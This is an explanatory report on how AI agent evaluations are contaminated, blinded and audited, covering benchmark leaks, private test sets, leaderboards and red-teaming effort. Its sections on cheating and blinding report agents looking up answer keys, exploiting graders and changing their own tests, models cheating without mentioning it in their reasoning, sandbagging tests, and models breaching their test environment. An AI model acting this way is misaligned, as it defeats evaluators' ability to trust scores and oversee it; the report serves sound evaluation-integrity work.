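A team can prevent much of this dependence by keeping all variants of a template on the same side of the split, as a locked protocol requires. In Tallam's suite, a random split would probably put variants of most templates on both sides, so a developer could learn from a training variant how to handle its test counterpart. Holding out six whole templates would test the agent on patterns of missing evidence that its developer hadn't worked with. An estimate from six templates would be rough, as is one from only two grids.

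Splitting by author means that the people who write the test have not written any training items, as Geva and colleagues recommend. A language model counts as an author here, and so does the person who wrote its instructions. Splitting by source goes further. As the results for legal work show, new tasks from the same benchmark can miss weaknesses that tasks from another benchmark expose.

Altering existing items is cheaper, but it often achieves little. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark whose questions a model has already trained on. They measured two things:

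- Fidelity is the share of questions on which an untrained model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the old and new versions.
- Resistance is the share of updated questions on which a model's result stays the same after it trains on the originals.

Sixteen of the methods tried to preserve the meaning, such as by swapping synonyms, adding typing errors or translating. None of them gave significantly better resistance than leaving the questions alone on every benchmark it was tested on. Small edits didn't help, and large ones sometimes spoiled the question, as when one method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about voting in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

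The other four methods had a language model write new questions based on the old ones. They gave better resistance on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tested them, but their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. Low fidelity is a drawback when the aim is to preserve the original benchmark, but it matters less for an independent test, because a fresh sample of questions wouldn't reproduce the old results item by item either. The new questions need checking by hand, since the model may get the answers wrong.

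The most useful alterations for testing an agent change the correct response, as the reservation did in the library's twin item. The request about the land next to bus 97 could have a twin in which the client wants to connect "a 25-megawatt solar farm". The agent should ask a question about the original request but start the study for the twin. An agent that has learned to ask about everything will pass the original and fail the twin, so the pair can expose a lesson that the agent applies too widely, which rewording either request would not do.

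Finally, a team can run a control benchmark before and after a change. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a benchmark from the same field, with the model scoring well above chance on it. If scores rise on the main suite but not on the control, that suggests the change was narrow. The control must also leave room for scores to rise, and the power-system tasks that Huang and colleagues collected leave almost none for a strong agent.

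Grid-Mind lacks a comparison with and without lessons, which could include requests written by engineers at a utility. If the lessons helped on both of Shamseldein's own suites but not on the engineers' requests, they would have captured something that those two suites share.

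## By what other routes can test information reach an agent?

A team can split its training and test items by author and source and still get a contaminated score. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five routes by which information about a test's answers can reach an AI system. Four of them involve the model's training data. The fifth matters most for agents, because an agent with a search tool or access to files can find the answers during the test.

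### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only if it lets the system reach the score by means other than the capability the score is meant to measure. They sort types of contamination by what the information is about and which safeguard it gets past.

| Type | What reaches the system | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any wording | A web crawler copies a public exam and its answers into a model's training data | Keep the items private |
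| Derivative | The material behind the item | The authors of a private genetics test base it on published case reports, which are in the training data | Track the sources, and write items that no single source answers |
| Temporal | How things turned out | A test asks which gene causes a disease, using only early evidence, but the training data includes the later discovery | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
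| Distributional | A familiar pattern | A model solves a newly written word problem of a common type, but fails when someone adds an irrelevant clause | Alter the items and compare the scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | An agent searches the web for the question and opens a page with the answer key | Isolate the agent and review its transcripts |

A reworded or translated copy of an item still counts as direct contamination, because keeping the original private would have prevented it.

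The distributional type is the hardest to define, since recognising a familiar kind of problem is part of being good at it. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold, but they ask evaluators to choose in advance some changes that should not affect scores, such as new names or numbers, and to report scores with and without them. If scores drop by more than chance would explain, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model relies on the familiar pattern.

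### What a private test set closes

Angulo and colleagues claim that keeping a test set private closes only the direct route, and the evidence mostly supports them. The published case reports behind a genetics test remain available even if the test is private, and a question about a past discovery remains easy for any model trained after the discovery. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with murder mysteries showed that secrecy also doesn't help when a test follows familiar patterns.

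However, the claim assumes that only the items are private. Suppose a utility freezes a grid agent and tests it on the next few hundred connection requests the utility receives. The requests and the studies behind them are unpublished, and nobody knew the outcomes when the model's training ended, so this test closes the direct, derivative and temporal routes. The requests will still follow familiar patterns, but that isn't a flaw if the utility only wants to know how the agent handles requests like these.

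A private test set also makes answers harder to acquire, because an agent can't look up an answer key that nobody has put online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends private test sets partly for this reason. Private test sets can therefore do more than Angulo and colleagues suggest, but an agent may still find the source material, or an answer that someone left in the test environment.

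### Agents that look up the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often search agents find copies of the test they are taking. They ran three agents made by Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets.

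The agents did so for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2–4% on GPQA. The publishers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to their datasets, but other people had downloaded the questions and reposted them. In one run, the agent worked out its own answer, found the benchmark's answer and submitted that instead.

On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents scored at least ten points higher on flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might just have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this would change a score on the whole benchmark by about half a point, which matters only when two models are closely matched.

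The true effect could be larger, because the detector checked only web addresses on one site. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers limited searches to pages from before the benchmark's release. The excluded pages may have included both discussions of the test and legitimately useful information.

Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face and checked what the pages contained. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answer alongside the question for 24% of the questions drawn from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. On MedXpertQA, a newer set of medical questions, it did so for only about 1%. For the MedMCQA questions whose answers it had found, the agent was right about 95% of the time, compared with 87% overall.

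They estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's scores, which were 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those where its searches found no suspicious web address. But those questions may have been harder. The agent saw an outright answer to only three of the 149, so leaked answers could have added at most two points.

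Frequent leaks don't necessarily raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on medical board exams. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on those 100 questions, perhaps because it searched curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Keeping PubMedQA private would probably have made little difference, because the abstracts are public.

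### Did the answer make the difference?

A transcript may show that an agent opened a page with the answer, but the agent might have solved the problem anyway. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, separated the two by planting answers. They gave three language models 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each model took the questions under three conditions:

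- It could find only the intended sources.
- It could also find a document stating the correct answer.
- It could find the same document with a wrong answer of the same kind.

The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the correct answer was planted in the documents than when a wrong one was. The documents were otherwise matched, so the models were evidently using the answers. But the gap overstates the benefit of a leak because a wrong answer can mislead a model that would otherwise have succeeded.

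Leaks can also hide real differences between models. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models led the smaller by 5.0 points when they had only the intended sources, but trailed by 0.6 points when the correct answers were available, a gap too small to show which was better. Both models are older and fairly small. Luo and Peng planted the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often leaks occur in practice.

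Another version of the experiment split the answer between two documents, neither sufficient alone. Two models still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct version of the documents than with the wrong one. But a detector that searched for a single document covering both the question and the answer did worse than chance at separating these successes from honest ones. A reviewer who searches transcripts only for pages containing the whole answer could also miss answers split this way.

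### Cheating in government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. It used AI reviewers to search the records of its past agent tests for cheating, and people checked each successful case. The models dated from 2025 or earlier.

Cybench is a set of security puzzles in which the answer is a hidden string. GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding published solutions, and o3, another OpenAI model, did so once. Agents also found one puzzle's answer in a configuration file, where someone had accidentally left it. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix old bugs in real software. Twice, o3 read a newer version of the code in which the bug was already fixed. Hiding the list of bugs wouldn't have prevented this, because the repaired code was public.

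Hamin and Edelman estimate that agents succeeded by obtaining the answers in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs. The highest rate of cheating, 4.8%, was on a partly private security benchmark, where agents satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. Angulo and colleagues leave this kind of cheating out of their taxonomy because the remedy is a better grader.

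*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that attempts to cheat were also much more common than successes in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own cyber tests. Every model AISI examined sometimes attempted to cheat, for instance by searching for solutions online. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no published result inflated by successful cheating.

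CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends several changes:

- Run coding tests fully offline. In cyber tests, allow agents to install software and visit only approved sites.
- Remove leftover solutions from the test environment.
- State the rules in the agent's instructions and enforce them. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions.
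- Use several AI reviewers to screen transcripts, give them the intended solution, and have people check what they flag.
- Share transcripts, or at least a representative sample, so that outsiders can look for problems.
- Specify what internet access each benchmark allows.

The last recommendation came from CAISI's experience of running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

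### Why each run needs its own check

The SWE-bench example shows why a benchmark's designers can't certify that it is free of acquired contamination. The same model can be tested with or without internet access, and with or without a leftover answer in its files. Even under identical settings, it may search for the answer in one run and not in the next, so only the people who ran the test can say what happened.

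Angulo and colleagues contrast this with the other four types, which they say designers can assess once, when they release the benchmark. That is too optimistic, because a benchmark that is clean for today's models can end up in the training data of next year's, and questions about future events stop being predictions once the outcomes are known. The training routes need a new check for each new model, and the acquired route needs one for each run.

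Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports corrections of this kind. Anthropic lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more instances of cheating. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the detector flagged 11 unintended solutions by a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The rerun gives a better estimate than marking all 11 wrong, because it shows which answers the agents could find without the leaks.

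Network isolation can show that an agent had no ordinary way to reach the web during a run. It doesn't rule out answers in the test environment, and it is unsuitable for testing a research agent that must search the web. Telling an agent not to look for answers is no substitute for isolation. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026 when models being tested breached the environment meant to contain them.

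Transcript review is better at finding leaks than at ruling them out. Wang and colleagues' detector missed about one in six of the leaked answers that people had identified in one set of medical questions. Commercial agents often reveal only a summary and a list of the pages they visited, so reviewers have less to check. AISI found that models often cheated without any mention of it in their written reasoning, and that asking them about it didn't reliably reveal it.

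An agent that has broken out of its environment may have altered its transcript, so the transcript is weak evidence. Evaluators then need records the agent cannot reach, such as a log of traffic leaving the network. Angulo and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report this monitoring separately from transcript review.

### A form to publish with each score

Angulo and colleagues propose that whoever publishes a score should also publish a short form with four fields:

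- **Strata:** scores for separate groups of items, such as rare and common diseases, with the number of items and the margin of error for each
- **Elicitation budget:** the harness and its version, the limits on time or computing, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose among them
- **Contamination controls:** "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable" for each of the five types
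- **Regeneration:** whether there is a published procedure for making fresh items

"Unknown" is a valid answer because most developers can't inspect the training data of the model they use. The reporter should say whether nobody could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential.

Angulo and colleagues describe a genetics agent that ran with the network off and had its transcripts reviewed. The example record lists acquired contamination as "controlled", but under the form's rule it should be "unknown" because nobody monitored the boundary of the test environment.

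Grid-Mind's evaluation predates the form, but its paper contains some of the information the form requires. Shamseldein gives results for each of nine kinds of request, which nearly fills the "strata" field. The "acquired" entry would have to state whether anyone cleared the agent's store of completed studies before the run.

The biggest weakness in the 84% score is Shamseldein's adaptive reuse of fifteen scenarios. The form has no obvious place to report this, because its five types cover the model's training data and the run itself. The nearest fit is direct contamination, since holding out the scenarios would have prevented the problem, and the accurate entry would be "not controlled".

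### What 38 documents disclosed

To see how much evaluators already report, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read system cards (developers' reports on their models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. The coders took the first capability score in each document and recorded, under eight headings, the information given about it. The disclosure rates are based on 38 documents, except the rate for acquired contamination, which could apply to only 21. Agreement between the coders was measured on 29 documents that they hadn't discussed during a pilot.

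| Heading | Fully reported | At least mentioned | Coders gave the same code | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 |

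Only two of the 38 documents (5%) fully reported controls on direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The method makes some documents look worse than they are. For example, a system card might describe its checks on Humanity's Last Exam in detail but get no credit because its first score came from another benchmark. The audit therefore measures what readers learn about a typical score rather than a document's most thorough reporting.

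The weak agreement between the coders is a more serious limitation. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. When one coder recoded some of the documents, kappa between the first and second codings was 0.84, so the low figures are not just the result of one person's carelessness.

The zeros for derivative and distributional contamination are partly an effect of the statistic. Almost none of the documents covered these types, so chance alone would produce high agreement. This doesn't explain the results for strata and acquired contamination, which also fell short on a measure designed for lopsided data. Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements about acquired contamination were over whether the heading applied to the document.

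An author of the paper settled the disputes after the agreement figures were final. Depending on how they were settled, the share of documents fully reporting controls on acquired contamination could have ranged from 0% to 45%. The reported 5% is therefore much less certain than it looks, and acquired contamination is the type that matters most for agents.

Angulo and colleagues have since replaced the vague instruction with a step-by-step rule, but nobody has tested the new rule. Evaluators filling in the form about their own test should find it easier than the coders did, since they know which tools the agent had. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' answers, because they can't tell from the form whether an answer is false, only whether one is missing.

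## Who should be blinded, and what does a third party add?

Blinding reduces how much readers have to take on trust, because developers who can't see a test's items can't fit the agent to them. Shamseldein acknowledged that Grid-Mind's evaluation was not yet a blinded third-party benchmark. Blinding and third-party involvement are separate requirements, because a team can blind parts of its own test, and an outside organisation can run a test whose items the developers have already read.

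### Four kinds of blinding

| Who lacks what information | Bias it prevents | Can an internal team do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't see the items | Fitting the agent to the test | Yes, if someone outside the development work writes and keeps the items |
| Item writers don't know the agent's weaknesses or recent fixes | Writing items that avoid the weaknesses or suit the fixes | Seldom, because colleagues hear about both |
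| Graders don't know which system gave an answer | Marking a favoured system generously | Yes, at little cost |
| The system can't tell that it is being tested | Behaviour that differs from ordinary use | Only in part |

A researcher working alone, as Shamseldein did, can freeze the agent and then collect new items, but still decides what kinds to include.

Blinding the item writers is harder inside a company. A colleague who has heard about a new clarification rule may write many requests with missing details, which the agent now handles, or avoid requests known to cause trouble. Choosing items by their results also distorts scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any later model. Similarly, if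 developers test a new version of an agent on the old version's failures, the result will be flattering. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the score would rise even if the agent had not changed. A contractor who knows the job but has never seen the agent's results avoids both problems.

Graders need blinding only where they use judgement. A program that compares two due dates applies the same rule to every version, but a person who scores an agent's explanation of a grid study may prefer the version they helped to build. The team can remove the version names, shuffle old and new answers together and give them to a colleague to score. Similarly, users of Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, write a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and pick the more helpful one (Bansal and Maini, 2025, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*). This kind of blinding is imperfect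 because a grader may recognise a model's style.

### Tests that models recognise

Participants in a medical trial often don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because knowing can change what they do and report. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which participants who knew their treatment exaggerated their reported outcomes by 0.56 standard deviations. A language model may also behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested. It might follow rules more carefully than usual, or deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging.

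OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo, an outside evaluator. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on another task. Apollo then read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples, it found at least moderate signs that the model recognised that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It found no such signs in the comparison samples.

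The correct answers are reassuring, but they don't show what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the threat was real. The 52% comes from one contrived situation, so it doesn't measure how often the model recognises tests in general. The 0% doesn't prove that the model noticed nothing in the comparison samples, because written reasoning can leave things out, as AISI found when it looked for cheating.

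A team can make its test harder to recognise by using real requests and an exact copy of the working environment. It usually can't confirm that the model didn't recognise the test, because that requires reading the model's reasoning, which the company hosting the model may not reveal. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR, another outside evaluator, access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. The problem is most serious for safety tests, since there is little reason to expect a model to hold back on routine grid-connection requests.

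### What unblinded graders do in medicine

In some medical trials, two assessors judge the same patients and only one knows who received the treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues collected 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36%.

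The odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, and a value below 1 favours the treatment. If blinded assessors find a ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors with the average bias would find 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51. A 20% reduction in the odds would then look like a reduction of about half.

The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than the blinded ones in both groups, but the difference was larger among treated patients (35%) than among controls (18%). In the median trial, changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the resulting bias. On a 200-item agent test, 3% is six items. A team that checks its graders only by how often they agree could easily miss a bias of that size, since the medical assessors disagreed about 22% of patients in the median trial.

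*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports this result alongside two similar reviews. In those reviews, unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 0.23 standard deviations for outcomes measured on a scale, and hazard ratios by 27% for outcomes measured as the time until an event.

A later and larger study, MetaBLIND, found no clear effect of blinding assessors. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials with and without blinded assessors on the same medical question. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio between their estimated treatment effects was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference and values below 1 mean that unblinded trials exaggerate the effect. More subjective outcomes didn't show more exaggeration either.

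The studies' designs may explain part of the conflict. In the 21 trials, the two assessors judged the same patients and differed mainly in what they knew, whereas separate trials can also differ in their patients, doctors and methods. The 21 trials therefore give a cleaner comparison, but they are an unusual sample, since 15 of them concerned surgery or other procedures. MetaBLIND covered far more trials, and its interval is still consistent with an average exaggeration of 14%. Moustgaard and colleagues advise researchers to keep blinding until someone has replicated MetaBLIND.

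*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of the question. In trials where both blinded and unblinded assessors judged outcomes, the pooled ratio was 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92). The effect of unblinded assessors is therefore probably real, but smaller than the 36% in the earlier review. These figures don't transfer directly to agents, but they suggest that blinding graders is worth the small effort whenever scoring needs judgement, and that a score from unblinded graders still has some value.

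### New patients and unpublished proteins

Medical researchers also build models that predict a patient's risk of illness or death, and other teams sometimes test those models on their own patients. Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues followed up 127 new models and found published tests on outside patients for only 32 (*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent and reveals worse prognostic discrimination*, 2015).

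Accuracy usually fell in those tests. Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a patient who later falls ill above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median drop was about 0.05 when entirely different researchers ran the test and about 0.04 when some of the model's authors took part. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the new patients, regardless of who ran the test. An agent's developers might likewise learn more from items collected elsewhere than from having outsiders rerun the old ones.

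Biologists have run CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blinded contest for prediction software, every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose three-dimensional shapes they have worked out but not published, or expect to work out soon. The organisers release each protein's chemical sequence, and teams submit predicted shapes by a deadline. Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

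CASP hides the answers rather than the questions, which works because nobody has published them yet. The laboratories also choose proteins for their own research, without regard to how easily software can predict their structures. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020, a leak was an unlikely explanation. The main limits are that a round has only dozens of proteins and these aren't a random sample of all proteins.

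A utility that tests a frozen grid agent on its newest connection requests gets the same protection, because its engineers haven't finished the studies yet.

### Hidden test servers and private leaderboards

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the explanation of what the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that it does. They follow the example of the SAT, an American university admissions test, whose makers keep questions that are still in use secret but publish studies of how well scores predict university grades.

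AI evaluators already use several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | What stays hidden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test server | NIST's face recognition tests | The test images, often even afterwards | Outsiders can't inspect the items |
| Private leaderboard | SEAL, run by the data company Scale AI | The questions and thresholds | The curator has commercial ties to developers |
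| Public vote | Chatbot Arena | The models' names during voting | Developers have been able to choose which result to publish |
| Outside evaluator with an access agreement | Tests of OpenAI's models by METR and Apollo | Varies with the agreement | The developer decides who gets access |

A hidden server gives the strongest protection when developers hand over their software, as they do for NIST's face recognition tests, because the images never leave the testers' machines. Companies seldom hand over their best language models, so an evaluator has to send every question to the developer's servers. The developer could record the questions there, so they may no longer be private after their first use. Scale AI tries to limit this risk by excluding models that may already have seen its questions. A contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions would also help, though an outsider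 would find it hard to check whether the developer complied.

### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena blinds its graders and gets fresh prompts from the public every day, but its rankings could still favour some developers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish a score for only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

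To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from that noise.

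The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena, which runs the website, objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. LMArena's figure is more believable as an estimate of the gain from luck alone. But real versions also differ in quality, so a developer can pick the one that appeals most to the Arena's voters, and new votes wouldn't erase that advantage.

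If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. If the website pooled those votes with 3,000 earlier ones, the earlier votes would make up 60% of the total, and about seven of the eleven points gained by luck would remain. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove all eleven.

The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. LMArena says that any developer may test several versions and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. But Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argues that LMArena's first replies did not address the central problem, unpublished scores. Singh and colleagues want every result to stay public and suggest limiting private versions to, for example, three at a time.

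The Arena doesn't fully blind developers to its items either, because they can collect the prompts that reach their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

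### What an outside evaluator can add

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to accept a flattering result. METR estimates an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then threw out successes in which the agent had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring, which reduced the estimate to about six hours. A developer's own staff could do the same review, but it would have roughly halved their product's score.

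Outsiders can also underestimate an agent, especially if they use a weak harness or stop too early. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by AISI in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report the claim they are testing, their checks for faulty tasks and sandbagging, and much of what Angulo and colleagues' form covers.

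It also wants evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own agent software. That is sensible advice for finding out what a model can do, but it means that the company under test supplies the access, some of the tools and guidance on using them. A report should therefore say whether the developer could delay, edit or block it.

Some outside assessors review a developer's tests without running their own. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI invited outside assessors to examine its methods and results rather than repeat expensive experiments. Reviewers can find errors this way, but they depend on the records the developer gives them.

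### The case against secrecy

Hiding a benchmark's items makes its mistakes harder to find, and mistakes are common. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that could score an agent's work incorrectly. All ten had gaps in how they reported results.

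| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can change the tests that grade them | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | The tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader accepts some wrong or empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
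| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, beating an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Outsiders could discover this because all ten benchmarks were open source. If τ-bench had been private, a buyer would have seen the 38% with no way to learn that an agent could earn it by doing nothing. Openness doesn't guarantee good items, since the people who built these benchmarks missed the faults, but outsiders can't tell whether private benchmarks have fewer.

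These findings also count against hiding the scoring rules along with the questions. Truong and colleagues propose this because developers can exploit a rule they know. But many of the faults in the table were in the scoring, and an outsider could have found some of them from the grading code alone. Publishing that code and a few sample tasks, while hiding the real questions and answers, gives up some protection against gaming but lets outsiders spot faults such as a grader that accepts an empty reply.

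A curator may also depend on the companies it ranks. Scale AI ranks AI developers' models and also sells training data to those developers. The same company, and perhaps the same annotators, would have shaped both the training data and the test questions, so the two could resemble each other. This could help a client even if Scale never shares a question. Readers therefore also have to trust that the curator is independent.

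### Letting outsiders check a hidden test

Curators can publish part of a hidden test and keep the rest secret. In PeerBench, which Wohnig and colleagues have proposed and prototyped, item writers publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance. A random selection of items later becomes public so that others can check them. The system also retires some items each round. Researchers can then study these items, but nobody can use them for new scores.

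A random sample is good at revealing common faults but less good at revealing rare ones. Suppose a test has 400 items, 20 of them faulty, and the curator releases 40 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one faulty item is about 88%. If only one item in the test is faulty, the chance is 10%. The selection has to be random, because a curator who picks the sample will naturally pick good items.

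Delayed publication lets outsiders check everything, but only after people have used the scores. The curator then has to correct old results, pay for new items and show that they are about as hard as the old ones. Otherwise an agent's higher score could reflect easier items.

An independent auditor can agree to keep the test items secret and inspect all of them before anyone relies on a score. Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes some simple checks, such as running a solver that should pass every task and inspecting any task with surprising results. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault in τ-bench. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they found and fixed faults that had inflated scores by 33 percentage points. Auditors can have paying clients too, so they should disclose in the audit report who paid for it and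 whether they were free to publish unfavorable findings.

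## What changes when outsiders write the adversarial prompts?

People who set out to break an agent usually find failures that its developers' own tests missed. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported that the best existing attack on one agent worked 11% of the time, while the best new attack a team wrote for it worked 81% of the time. Neither figure estimates how often the agent gets an ordinary request wrong.

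### Three measures of failure

Testers can count how many ordinary requests an agent gets wrong, which requires a representative sample of user requests. They can also run a fixed list of hard prompts and count the failures. Or they can ask people to cause a specific failure and record how many attempts, hours or dollars it takes. These people can learn from each response before trying again.

The library's agent could do well on two of these measures and badly on the third. It might handle 90% of real renewal requests and pass all thirty awkward prompts on its developer's list. But a reader who badly wants to keep a reserved book might still, after twenty minutes of trying, find wording that gets it renewed.

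The effort needed to break a system can also reveal progress that a count of broken systems hides. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts got past the safeguards against harmful help in every language model system they tested, but the time they needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a similar increase for some models, from ten minutes to seven hours. It also shows that the effort depends on the kind of harmful help sought, with five hours needed for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

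### What 24 passes out of 24 can show

Grid-Mind passed all 24 of its "adversarial-like" scenarios, which were mostly awkward requests. Suppose they had been a random sample from some larger population of prompts. If the agent fails on a share p of that population, the chance that it passes 24 in a row is (1 − p)^24. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

An agent that fails 11.7% of adversarial prompts still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing 24 in a row, so a perfect score on 24 prompts gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 11.7% on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 passes in a row.

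The bound doesn't apply to Grid-Mind because its 24 scenarios weren't a random sample. Even if they were, the bound would be little help in assessing attacks, because an attacker looks for a prompt that works and reuses it rather than picking prompts at random. An agent that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 24 random prompts about 98% of the time, but someone who learned to write the failing kind could make it fail almost every time.

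### Why a developer's own list gets easier

Developers usually write hard prompts after seeing a failure, so over time the list becomes a record of problems they have already solved. It is worth running after every change to catch faults that come back, but a perfect score mostly shows that the fixes still work.

Shamseldein's test of the safeguards against invented numbers had a related weakness. Its questions covered a failure he had already seen, and they didn't provoke it again.

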